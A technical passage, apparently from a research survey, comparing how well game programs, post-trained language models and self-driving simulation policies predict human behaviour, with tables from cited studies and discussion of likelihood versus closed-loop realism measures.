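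BRBot resembles the player in the earlier example who always chooses A. It learned the best response to the cloned policy, with no penalty for departing from that policy in its own play. In the tournament it was not clearly worse than Diplodocus, but in a larger test against other programs it scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the difference to the cloned policy's blunders. A program that trains only against a clone learns to exploit mistakes that people seldom make. Diplodocus also trains against players that make fewer of these mistakes.

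Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked several agents through training, measuring their scores against six human-like programs and their accuracy at predicting moves in about 630 held-out human games. DORA and DNVI diverged from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus-High improved its score substantially and kept its accuracy high. DNVI also starts from a policy cloned from human play, but it then trains without a penalty for departing from that policy. The difference is therefore probably due to Diplodocus-High's continuing penalty, not to its starting point alone.

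These curves measure the accuracy of the trained network before search. In the tournament, Diplodocus chose its orders after a search with a much weaker penalty than either value Diplodocus-High had used in training, so the accuracy of its play may have been lower than the curve suggests. Bakhtin and colleagues do not report the likelihood that either the network or the full program assigns to human orders.

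## Language models: prediction of people before and after post-training

Researchers can often trace a change in a game program to a single step, such as adding search, but a language model goes through several kinds of training. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning often comes last. Most studies of how well language models predict people compare the base model with the finished one. They usually find that the finished model predicts people less well, but they can't separate the effects of the post-training stages.

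### Psychology experiments

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses, in tasks including gambling, memory tests, economic games and moral dilemmas. In one experiment, people read strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and pressed E for a real word and R for a made-up one. Each model's score is its average cross-entropy on the participants' responses.

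Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, and averaged it over the experiments. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, predicted people worse than their base models by 0.11. The difference was 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that can also process images.

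These effects are small. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.14 means that a random score from the reasoning model is worse than a random score from its base model 54% of the time. But the base model scored better in almost every direct comparison. Converting these effect sizes into nats of forward KL requires the standard deviations, because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation.

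The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models in predicting people has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period. Newer post-training therefore reduces this ability more than older post-training did, but developers changed so much between generations that the cause is unclear from the trend.

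Sharpening is one possible explanation for the drop in likelihood, but it does not change top-1 accuracy. Binz and colleagues measured accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that post-trained models were less accurate too, so some of the models' preferences must have changed. Determining how much of the drop in likelihood comes from changed preferences and how much from overconfidence requires the tests for sharpening described later.

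Binz and colleagues scored the reasoning models without sampling a reasoning trace, so the effect size of 0.14 describes how the models predict people without first generating one.

The losses were largest in reasoning tasks and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues find the psycholinguistics result unsurprising, because a base model is a model of human language and post-training gives it a different objective.

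The researchers also tried to recover some accuracy by giving the models information about each participant, including age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and it was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

Post-training can also make a model better at predicting people. Researchers fine-tuned the language model Centaur by behavioural cloning on human responses from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This suggests that the other models lost likelihood because of what their developers trained them to do, not because further training is inherently harmful.

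### Repeated games and single decisions

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players divide a sum of money that loses value with each round of disagreement. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows the quality of a product sends messages to a buyer over 20 rounds. In the negotiation game, players negotiate the price of a single item. The other decisions come from ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, which are matrix games, meaning that a small table gives the payoffs.

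For each decision, Shapira and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the valid options and rescaled them to add up to 1. This removes the penalty for putting probability on badly formatted answers. They then calculated the correlation between the model's probabilities and what people did, and counted which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They dropped a pair from a task if either model gave the valid options less than 80% of its probability, or if both models had correlations below 0.3, so the totals in the table differ.

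| Task | Pairs won by base–post-trained model | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | – | – |
| One-shot matrix games | 14–57 | – | – |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28–62 | – | – |

Across the four kinds of repeated game, base models won 213 comparisons against post-trained models and lost 22, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. Part of this advantage came from the prompt format, since the main comparison used each post-trained model's chat template but plain text for the base models. The ratio fell to 5 to 1 with plain text for both, and was similar with the chat template for both. The post-trained models were ahead in first rounds, one-shot games and lotteries.

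Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal using the social-science distinction between normative theories, which describe how people should act, and descriptive theories, which describe how they do act. Post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, so it moves the model towards normative behaviour. This improves predictions where people roughly follow the norm. In repeated games, people also bluff, retaliate and build reputations, and a normative model fails to predict this. Simple forgetting is a poor explanation, because a model that had forgotten how people behave should also have done worse on single decisions.

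To test the idea, Shapira and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models, so post-training moved predictions towards the equilibrium. But raters don't necessarily approve of equilibrium play. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, while a rater would probably approve of cooperation. The test is therefore more direct evidence of a shift towards textbook game theory than of a shift towards behaviour that people endorse.

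Another explanation is that base models may be better at picking up a player's habits from earlier rounds, because pretraining teaches them to continue a document in the way it began. This would also mean they have no advantage in round one, when there are no earlier rounds to learn from. The amount of history available might explain why Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted lottery choices better. Models in the Psych-201 tests could read a participant's earlier responses, while those in the lottery test predicted the choices of about 30 people at once, with no history. Scoring first responses in Psych-201 separately from later ones would help decide between the explanations.

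*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict the spread of people's answers, found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them on questions where people were divided. The effect changed sign at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 1 is an even split. For two options, that is a 76/24 split. Overconfidence alone could produce this pattern. A policy that gives the popular option 95% probability has a forward KL of 0.02 nats if people split 90/10, but 0.56 nats if they split 60/40.

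Correlation is a weaker test than likelihood because it ignores the overall level of the probabilities. Suppose people accept one offer 60% of the time and another 80% of the time. A model that predicts 2% and 4% correlates perfectly with these rates, but its cross-entropy is 2.47 nats, against a minimum of 0.59. The ratio of 10 to 1 therefore does not measure a difference in demonstration likelihood. The 235 comparisons are also not independent, since many of the models are closely related and all of them predict the same people. Base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, which is more persuasive than the ratio.

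### Ordinary text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, had already found that assistants predict ordinary text less well than the base models they are built from. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models, and of assistants built from them, on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, recent BBC news, instructions with answers, and three sets of conversations with assistants. The assistants had higher perplexity on all nine, even the conversations, which resemble what they were trained to produce. In two of the three sets of conversations, a language model wrote the assistant's side, so the dialogue results only partly measure prediction of human writing.

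Li and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on training text from the same collections. The assistants still had higher perplexity than base models given the same extra training. If the assistants had retained their knowledge of ordinary text and merely stopped using it, this short fine-tuning might have restored their performance. The loss was therefore more than superficial, though longer training might have closed the gap.

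A ranking test gave further evidence that the assistants rank tokens differently from their base models. Li and colleagues had the models predict the last word of a story passage and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to 10.0 for its chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter models. Sharpening alone cannot produce this increase because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

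The paper attributes these effects to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses the term loosely, since Tulu 2, one of the assistants built on Llama 2, learned from preferences through DPO instead.

### Does acting require a predictable future?

Li and colleagues argue that a model loses some ability to predict human text as a consequence of learning to act. A base model samples one of the many documents that could follow a prompt. Each token could be a mistake, and later tokens build on earlier ones. If the risk were 0.1% per token, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one mistake. A model that writes towards a goal can reduce this risk by keeping to continuations it can predict, but that leaves less probability for the other things people might write. The researchers conclude that a model with fixed capacity cannot be the best possible at both predicting and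 acting.

To look for predictable paths through the answers, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from both the Llama 2 base model and its chat version. They adjusted the sampling so that the two models used equally varied wording overall. For a typical prompt, the chat model's most common ten-token phrase still appeared in about 60 of its 100 answers, nearly twice as many as for the base model. Long phrases often recurred in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases "anchor spans" and think they work like the headings of an outline. While writing its own answers, the chat model gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with below 0.7 for the base model.

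This evidence shows that assistants follow predictable paths, but not that they have to. To plan, a model must predict its own next steps, but it need not expect other people to write the same way, as long as it can tell from the context whose text it is reading. For example, the chess program Allie takes players' ratings as input and predicts weak and strong players with the same network. On human text, the assistants that Li and colleagues tested gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so their higher perplexity there is not simply the result of giving probability to too few tokens.

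A model can also keep a broad distribution and act on only part of it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics problems, using either a pass-or-fail reward or the log-probability of the reference answer. When the models always chose the most probable next token, the pass-or-fail model solved 56% of problems and the log-probability model solved 57%. The log-probability model predicted the reference answers far better, with a log-probability of −0.44 nats per token against −2.11. But when the models sampled at temperature 1, the log-probability model's success rate fell to 44%, while the pass-or-fail model's stayed at 55%.

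For short answers, the trade-off appears if the policy samples from the same distribution that the evaluator scores, and largely disappears if the policy always gives its most probable answer. Choosing the most probable token may work less well in long texts, where a locally likely token can lead to a poor paragraph. The trade-off also doesn't always hold, since a moderate amount of search improved both the play and the predictions of chess and Go programs that combine search with a cloned policy.

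The argument is strongest when the policy has to act and people do many different things, some of them bad. In those situations, a policy that samples its actions and earns much more reward than people must make many human actions less likely. The argument doesn't explain as well why an assistant gets worse at predicting Wikipedia or the news, where it has nothing to accomplish. That loss is more likely a side effect of changing parameters used for both acting and predicting text, and different training might avoid it.

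### Losses before reinforcement learning

Demonstration likelihood can fall while preference scores rise even without reinforcement learning. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired people to write example answers to users' requests and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 training prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained for 16 passes because further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

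This all happened during the supervised stage, which trains the model to maximise the likelihood of the training demonstrations. A likely reason is that after many passes the model becomes very confident in certain ways of answering. Cross-entropy penalises it heavily whenever a new demonstrator writes something else, but a person rating a single answer judges only whether that answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score, so an evaluator who uses it as the reference policy will miss the likelihood already lost during supervised training.

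Before reinforcement learning, the reward was shifted so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. In theory, the likelihood of those demonstrations would therefore peak when the policy's average reward on the same prompts reached zero.

Few developers release checkpoints from each stage of training. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), this is why the effect of each stage on likeness to people remains unclear, though OLMo is a notable exception. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 checkpoints of OLMo's successor, Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the vectors. The table shows how many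 percentage points of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning on the base model) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the first two lines, supervised fine-tuning and DPO removed most of the diversity. Reinforcement learning changed it little on average, but in some cases the effect was large. On grade-school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line.

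RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when it comes first, because these models also improved little on the same problems, and a policy that gains little reward would not have to lose much variety. The RL-Zero models solved 49% to 61% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on the effects of another developer's reinforcement learning. In its supervised stage, Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning. Training on model-written text differs from behavioural cloning of people, although both are called supervised fine-tuning.

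Diversity is only indirect evidence about demonstration likelihood. A policy can give varied answers that no person would give, and some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers only. This left 83% of the drop in diversity on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. Most of the variety lost on the programming problems came from mistakes the model no longer made.

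### Reinforcement learning on its own

Two papers on forgetting suggest why reinforcement learning might disturb a model less than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) trained models on a new task with each method and measured how much performance dropped on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting across tasks and models. *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same pattern when both methods did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, which favours solutions close to the original policy, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the policy towards text it was unlikely to generate.

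*RL's Razor* found that supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning, or less, depending on its training targets. In a small image-classification experiment, many different answer distributions were correct. When the paper used the one closest to the original model as the target for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model also reproduced that model's balance of accuracy and forgetting. These experiments measured forgetting by performance on other tasks, so they show only that reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, not that it preserves the probability of human responses.

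Kwiatkowski and colleagues make a more direct comparison by scoring instruction-tuned models immediately before and after reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. In the table, success is the share of problems solved when the model always chooses the most probable token. MATH and DeepScaleR are collections of math problems.

| Model and problems | Success before | Success after | Log-probability before (nats per token) | Log-probability after |
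|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17% | 43% | −4.21 | −2.63 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21% | 56% | −2.19 | −2.11 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10% | 29% | −4.92 | −2.77 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14% | 38% | −2.57 | −3.55 |

The reference answers became more likely in three of the four cases. In theory, they should when every demonstration earns the full reward, as correct answers do. All these scores use a single reasoning trace per problem, so the fall in the last row may be partly an artefact of the estimate. A larger limitation is that a short correct answer is weak evidence of how people behave. People's wrong answers, or the way they set out their working, could have become less likely at the same time.

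Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, also measured both scores before and after reinforcement learning. They trained five small models on each of three kinds of text, for 15 runs in total. Each run went through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and then 250 steps of reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty. Perplexity rose in ten runs, stayed the same in three and fell in two, though most changes were small.

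Reward increased by a statistically significant amount in only three runs. Two of these used TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by language models. The third used Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity rose from 16.7 to 16.9, a drop in log-likelihood of 0.012 nats per token. In another run on Wikipedia text, reward fell and perplexity rose from 25.4 to 27.5, so lower likelihood does not always come with higher reward. The paper's methods section describes measuring perplexity on text that the models generated, but a later table gives the same figures as the perplexity of reference text. Only the perplexity of reference text is a form of demonstration likelihood.

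### What base-to-final comparisons leave open

On a fixed set of demonstrations, the change in log-likelihood from the base model to the final model is the sum of the changes at each stage:

total change = (supervised − base) + (DPO − supervised) + (final − DPO)

If reinforcement learning is the last stage, only the last term measures its effect. A total loss of 0.30 nats could consist of a loss of 0.35 in the first two stages and a gain of 0.05 in the third. The effect sizes from Binz and colleagues, the win counts from Shapira and colleagues and the perplexities from Li and colleagues all compare base models with post-trained ones. They are good evidence that current post-training makes models worse at predicting people in many settings, but they do not show that reinforcement learning contributed to the loss. Even in a "reasoning model", the loss may come from earlier stages, since the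 Think models had lost most of their diversity before reinforcement learning began.

Even the last term depends on the training that came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that the same kind of reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity in Think, where it was already low, and reduced it in Instruct. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning in general, an evaluator would have to apply it to several starting points and compare each result with its own reference policy.

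An evaluator could score Olmo 3's base, supervised, DPO and final checkpoints on the held-out participants in Psych-201, using the same prompt format for each and sampled reasoning traces for the Think models. Scoring the RL-Zero models as well would show the effect of reinforcement learning without the supervised and DPO stages. Reporting the gain in task reward next to each change in likelihood would distinguish a stage that preserves the model's fit to human behaviour from one that barely changed the model.

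## Driving and robot control: likelihood against behaviour in simulation

A driving policy picks a new action up to ten times a second, and every action changes its next observation. Demonstration likelihood is an open-loop evaluation, which leaves out this feedback because the evaluator always moves on to the next recorded situation, wherever the policy would have steered. In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions determine which situations it meets next, so a policy that drifts off the road has to continue from there.

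### How small errors compound

Suppose two policies each make mistakes on 1% of steps in recorded situations, and each drives for 8 seconds, or 80 steps. The first recovers from every mistake immediately and spends an average of 0.8 steps in trouble. The second never recovers from its first mistake, which takes it into situations unlike any in its training data, and it spends an average of 25 steps in trouble.

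Steering errors build up in a similar way. Let x be the car's distance from the path a person drove. At each step, the policy drifts a further distance e and corrects a share c of the distance it has already built up:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − c) xₜ + e, so after t steps xₜ = e [1 − (1 − c)ᵗ]/c

If a policy drifts 1 cm per step, its distance from the recorded path after 80 steps depends on how it responds to the error. A policy that corrects 10% of the distance at each step is 10 cm off, one that makes no corrections is 80 cm off, and one that increases the distance by 5% at each step is 9.7 m off. On the recorded path the distance is zero, so all three policies choose the same actions there and get the same likelihood score. The drift itself also has little effect on the score. If people's movements vary from step to step with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a constant bias of 1 cm lowers the score by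 0.02 nats per action.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, cloned four policies from different amounts of human driving and evaluated each by likelihood and by behaviour in simulation. In the simulations, each policy controlled a car in 10,000 held-out scenes while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A policy completed a scene if it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

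| Human driving data | Cross-entropy on held-out actions | Top-1 accuracy | Scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15.68 | 23% | 24% |
| 30 minutes | 5.27 | 36% | 37% |
| 3 hours | 1.64 | 48% | 54% |
| 30 hours | 1.27 | 53% | 67% |

Policies with better likelihood also drove better, but similar gains in driving came with very different gains in likelihood. Going from 10 to 30 minutes of data raised completion by 13 points and cut cross-entropy by 10.4, while going from 3 to 30 hours raised completion by the same amount but cut cross-entropy by only 0.4. The best clone failed a third of the scenes, even though 95% of its predictions were within five steps of the recorded value on a finely divided scale.

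Two policies can also have almost the same likelihood and behave quite differently. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained two networks to clone a simulated player of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Like real people in this fast game, the simulated player waited on about 55% of its turns. One network started from random weights. The other started from a network trained by self-play, and cloning changed only its last layer. Their cross-entropies on held-out data were 1.60 and 1.61, but the first network never delivered a soup, while the second earned a reward much closer to the demonstrator's. Yang and colleagues found that the first network's loss was low because it gave too much probability to waiting.

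Comparison with a simple baseline would have shown that the two networks' nearly equal scores were little evidence of whether either had learned to play. A policy that ignores the game, waits 55% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other five actions has a cross-entropy of about 1.41 nats, and both networks did worse.

### The Waymo realism score

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated road users, measures realism in closed loop. It uses nine-second traffic recordings from the self-driving company Waymo. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, set out the calculation. For each scene, the evaluator

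1. gives the policy the first second of the recording and has it simulate the next eight seconds 32 times;
2. computes a set of statistics for each road user, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, and whether it collided or left the road;
3. builds a histogram of each statistic from that road user's 32 simulated runs;
4. looks up the probability that the histogram gives to the recorded value at each time step;
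5. averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time and takes the exponential of the average;
6. averages the results over road users and combines the statistics into one score.

For one road user and one statistic F, steps 4 and 5 amount to

m = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(F(x\*ₜ))]

where x\*ₜ is what the road user really did at time t, p is the histogram and T is the number of time steps with a valid recording. If the histogram gives the recorded speed a probability of 0.5 at one step and 0.125 at the next, m is 0.25. One empty bin would make m zero, so the histogram needs a small count in every bin, much like mixing a policy with a uniform distribution.

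The nine statistics fall into three groups: kinematic, interactive and map-based. Like demonstration likelihood, the score measures how probable human behaviour is, in this case given the simulated behaviour. But it covers situations that result from the policy's own actions, and it compares summary statistics instead of actions. It therefore works for policies whose probabilities are not available.

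A perfect copy of human drivers would score below 1, because people vary. If drivers choose between A and B afresh at every time step and split 60/40, a perfect copy scores exp(−0.673), or 0.51, and an 80/20 policy scores 0.46. If each driver instead chooses once and keeps to it for the whole recording, the ranking reverses: the perfect copy averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the 80/20 policy averages 0.56. The score favours overconfident policies for lasting choices, such as which way to turn, because step 5 takes the exponential before step 6 averages over road users. In practice, though, Chang and colleagues report that sampling from the five most probable actions generally scores higher than always taking the top one.

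The score also treats the recording as the right answer. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, and the simulated car got a low map score for continuing along the road. In other scenes, sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, so simulated cars that drove safely got a low collision likelihood. A single recording is weak evidence about what people do in a scene, and only averaging over many scenes makes up for this.

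### Self-play with a little human data

Cornelisse and colleagues used their cloned policies as anchors for reinforcement learning. In each training scene, one policy controlled every road user, so it learned by driving among copies of itself. The reward was +1 for coming within two metres of the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The method, called spiced self-play, adds a penalty to the training loss:

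loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × average KL(τ ‖ π)

Here τ is the cloned anchor, π is the policy and λ is 0.075. The average is over situations that the policy reaches during training. The anchor is the first argument of the KL, whereas the usual reverse-KL penalty puts the policy first. Since the anchor is fixed, minimising this KL is the same as cloning the anchor's choices in the situations that the policy reaches, which behavioural cloning on recordings cannot do.

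The table compares the resulting policies with SMART, an imitation model that predicts traffic one short movement at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. SMART was also fine-tuned in closed loop. All policies drove among replayed traffic in 10,000 held-out scenes, and the realism column gives the Waymo score.

| Policy | Human driving data | Realism | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Scenes completed |
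|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | none | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | – | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | – | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | – | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and raised realism by 0.045, although the anchor on its own completed only 37% of scenes. More human data did not raise realism further, and collision rates for the larger anchors differed by less than their margins of error. SMART was the most realistic, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy with the 30-minute anchor. Its completion rate was also low, but that comparison is less fair because its training did not reward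 reaching a destination.

The 30-minute anchor made the policy more human-like. Task success hardly changed (96.7% against 96.8%), because fewer collisions made up for more cars leaving the road. Many ways of driving reach the destination safely and earn almost the same reward, so the penalty can shift the policy towards human-like ones with little loss of reward. During training, policies with and without an anchor became similarly good at reaching destinations, but the action probabilities of the policy without one became steadily less human-like.

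The anchored policies were still slower. They took 64 steps on average to finish an episode, while the policy without an anchor took 38, or 3.8 seconds. Training multiplies the reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a successful trip earns 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. The anchored policy therefore earns almost a quarter less of the discounted reward that training maximises, although people want to arrive on time rather than as early as physically possible.

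Without an anchor, the policy's simulated car was an average of 13.3 m from the recorded car along the direction of travel but only 2.4 m sideways, so it mostly took the right route far too fast. The anchor reduced these errors to 5.6 m and 1.3 m. Recorded trips last up to 90 steps, so the anchored policy probably still drives too fast.

The hardest impact, measured as the change in the car's velocity, fell from 14.8 m/s to 7.4 m/s. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the share of at-fault collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The 23.3% figure cannot be right if the mean impact was 2.10 m/s, as they report, because their severity shares imply a mean of at least 2.4 m/s.

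The method also uses human data beyond the thirty minutes. Every training scene takes its road layout, starting positions and destinations from a recording, and the best policies trained on 50,000 scenes. With 10 scenes and the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. The result shows that a policy needs few examples of human actions if it has many examples of the situations people drive in.

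### The limits of replayed traffic

Replayed cars do not react to the policy, so if it brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count a collision against the policy only if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. This leaves out unavoidable collisions, but also those where the policy cuts in sharply and is hit from behind.

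Replay also favours policies that keep to the recorded driver's timing, because everyone else's movements already fit around that driver. Some of the drop in collisions may therefore come from following the recording more closely rather than from better coordination. One way to test this is to compare replayed traffic with traffic that reacts. Cornelisse and colleagues did this on the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths. Their reactive traffic used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. The table shows at-fault collisions in these scenes for policies trained on 50,000 scenes.

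| Policy | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3-hour anchor | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30-hour anchor | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The anchors helped in both kinds of traffic, but less when other cars reacted, and the gain from the 3-hour anchor almost disappeared. In replayed traffic, the anchored policies clearly outperformed SMART in ordinary scenes but not in these difficult ones, where SMART's rate was 2.7%.

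Training against replayed traffic makes the problem worse. Policies trained that way caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. Testing only with replay would rank them first. None of these tests includes a real person who responds to the policy, so it is unknown how well the results apply to real roads.

### Rewarding likelihood under a human model

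Chang and colleagues had earlier used a much larger model as the anchor. Their method, SPACeR, trains a small self-play policy with a version of SMART as its reference policy ρ. The reference model sees the whole scene, while each simulated driver sees only what is within 50 metres. The reward for each action is

r = task reward + α ln ρ(a | s)

and a separate reverse-KL penalty with weight β keeps π close to ρ.

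The term ln ρ(a | s) is easy to confuse with demonstration likelihood. Demonstration likelihood averages ln π over what people did. SPACeR's reward averages ln ρ over what the policy did, and a policy maximises it by always taking the action that the reference considers most likely. If people split 60/40 between A and B and the reference knows this, always choosing A earns ln 0.6, or −0.511, while copying people earns −0.673, so this reward favours the policy with the worst possible demonstration likelihood. In general,

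Σ π(a) ln ρ(a) = −KL(π ‖ ρ) − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The reward therefore combines the usual reverse-KL penalty with a penalty on variety. For a single decision, using both terms gives an optimal policy proportional to ρ(a)^(1 + α/β) exp(task reward/β), which sharpens the reference even if every action earns the same task reward. With α = β, the 60/40 split becomes 69/31.

The experimental results are consistent with this. With the task reward alone, the Waymo score was 0.70. Adding the likelihood reward lowered it to 0.69, while adding the KL penalty instead raised it to 0.73. During training with the likelihood reward, the policy's entropy fell and its actions became more probable under the reference. With the KL penalty in place, the likelihood reward made no difference to the score, and removing the reward for reaching the destination raised realism slightly, to 0.74.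 Chang and colleagues note that the destination reward encourages agents to accelerate unnaturally, the same effect that shortened episodes to 38 steps in spiced self-play.

The full method scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without a reference and 0.766 for the strongest imitation model. It ran about ten times as fast as that model. Even a weak reference, which scored 0.64, produced a policy that scored 0.73. A policy that learns in closed loop can correct some of its reference's mistakes, which probably also explains why a 30-minute clone was a useful anchor.

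The two papers differ on how much a cloned anchor helps. Chang and colleagues found that a penalty towards a cloned policy raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716, although the clone had learned from the full Waymo dataset. They trained for a twentieth as many steps, and they used a weak penalty because a stronger one made training unstable. They also scored only vehicles, on 2% of the validation scenes, and replayed the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, so their realism scores are not directly comparable with those for spiced self-play.

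Realistic simulated drivers could replace replayed traffic in tests of other driving systems. Chang and colleagues scored a range of driving programs in three kinds of traffic: replayed, controlled by the imitation model, and controlled by SPACeR. Scores in replayed traffic correlated less with scores in SPACeR traffic than with scores in the imitation model's traffic. Chang and colleagues interpret the lower correlation as a sign that SPACeR's drivers react more. A poor simulator would also give a low correlation, so this interpretation relies on their videos of the drivers' behaviour.

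### When measures of human-likeness disagree

Yang and colleagues built three simulated Overcooked players and compared them with people on two measures, and a different model did best on each. The first measure was the cross-entropy of real players' actions, and the second was the reward each model earned as a fraction of the human level. The models differ in how often they wait and how noisy their choices are.

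| Simulated player | Chance of waiting | Cross-entropy | Reward fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to how often people wait | 50% | 1.62 | 0.631 |
| Fitted to people's actions | 45% | 1.81 | 0.318 |
| Fitted to people's reward | 4% | 3.19 | 0.805 |

The third player came closest to people in reward but was by far the worst at predicting what they did. The main reason is probably that it acts almost constantly, while people wait on about half of their turns. A model that gives waiting a probability of 4% loses 3.2 nats each time a person waits, compared with 0.7 nats for a model that gives it 50%. The third player still earns nearly the same reward as people because it makes up for worse choices by acting more often. It would be adequate for estimating how many soups a team will deliver, but not for training a partner that has to anticipate a person's next move.

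Another reason matching reward is a weak test is that reward is one number per game, and very different behaviour can produce the same number. A policy can also score well on likelihood just because one common action is easy to predict, as happened with the cloned network that never delivered a soup.

### Distances between trajectories

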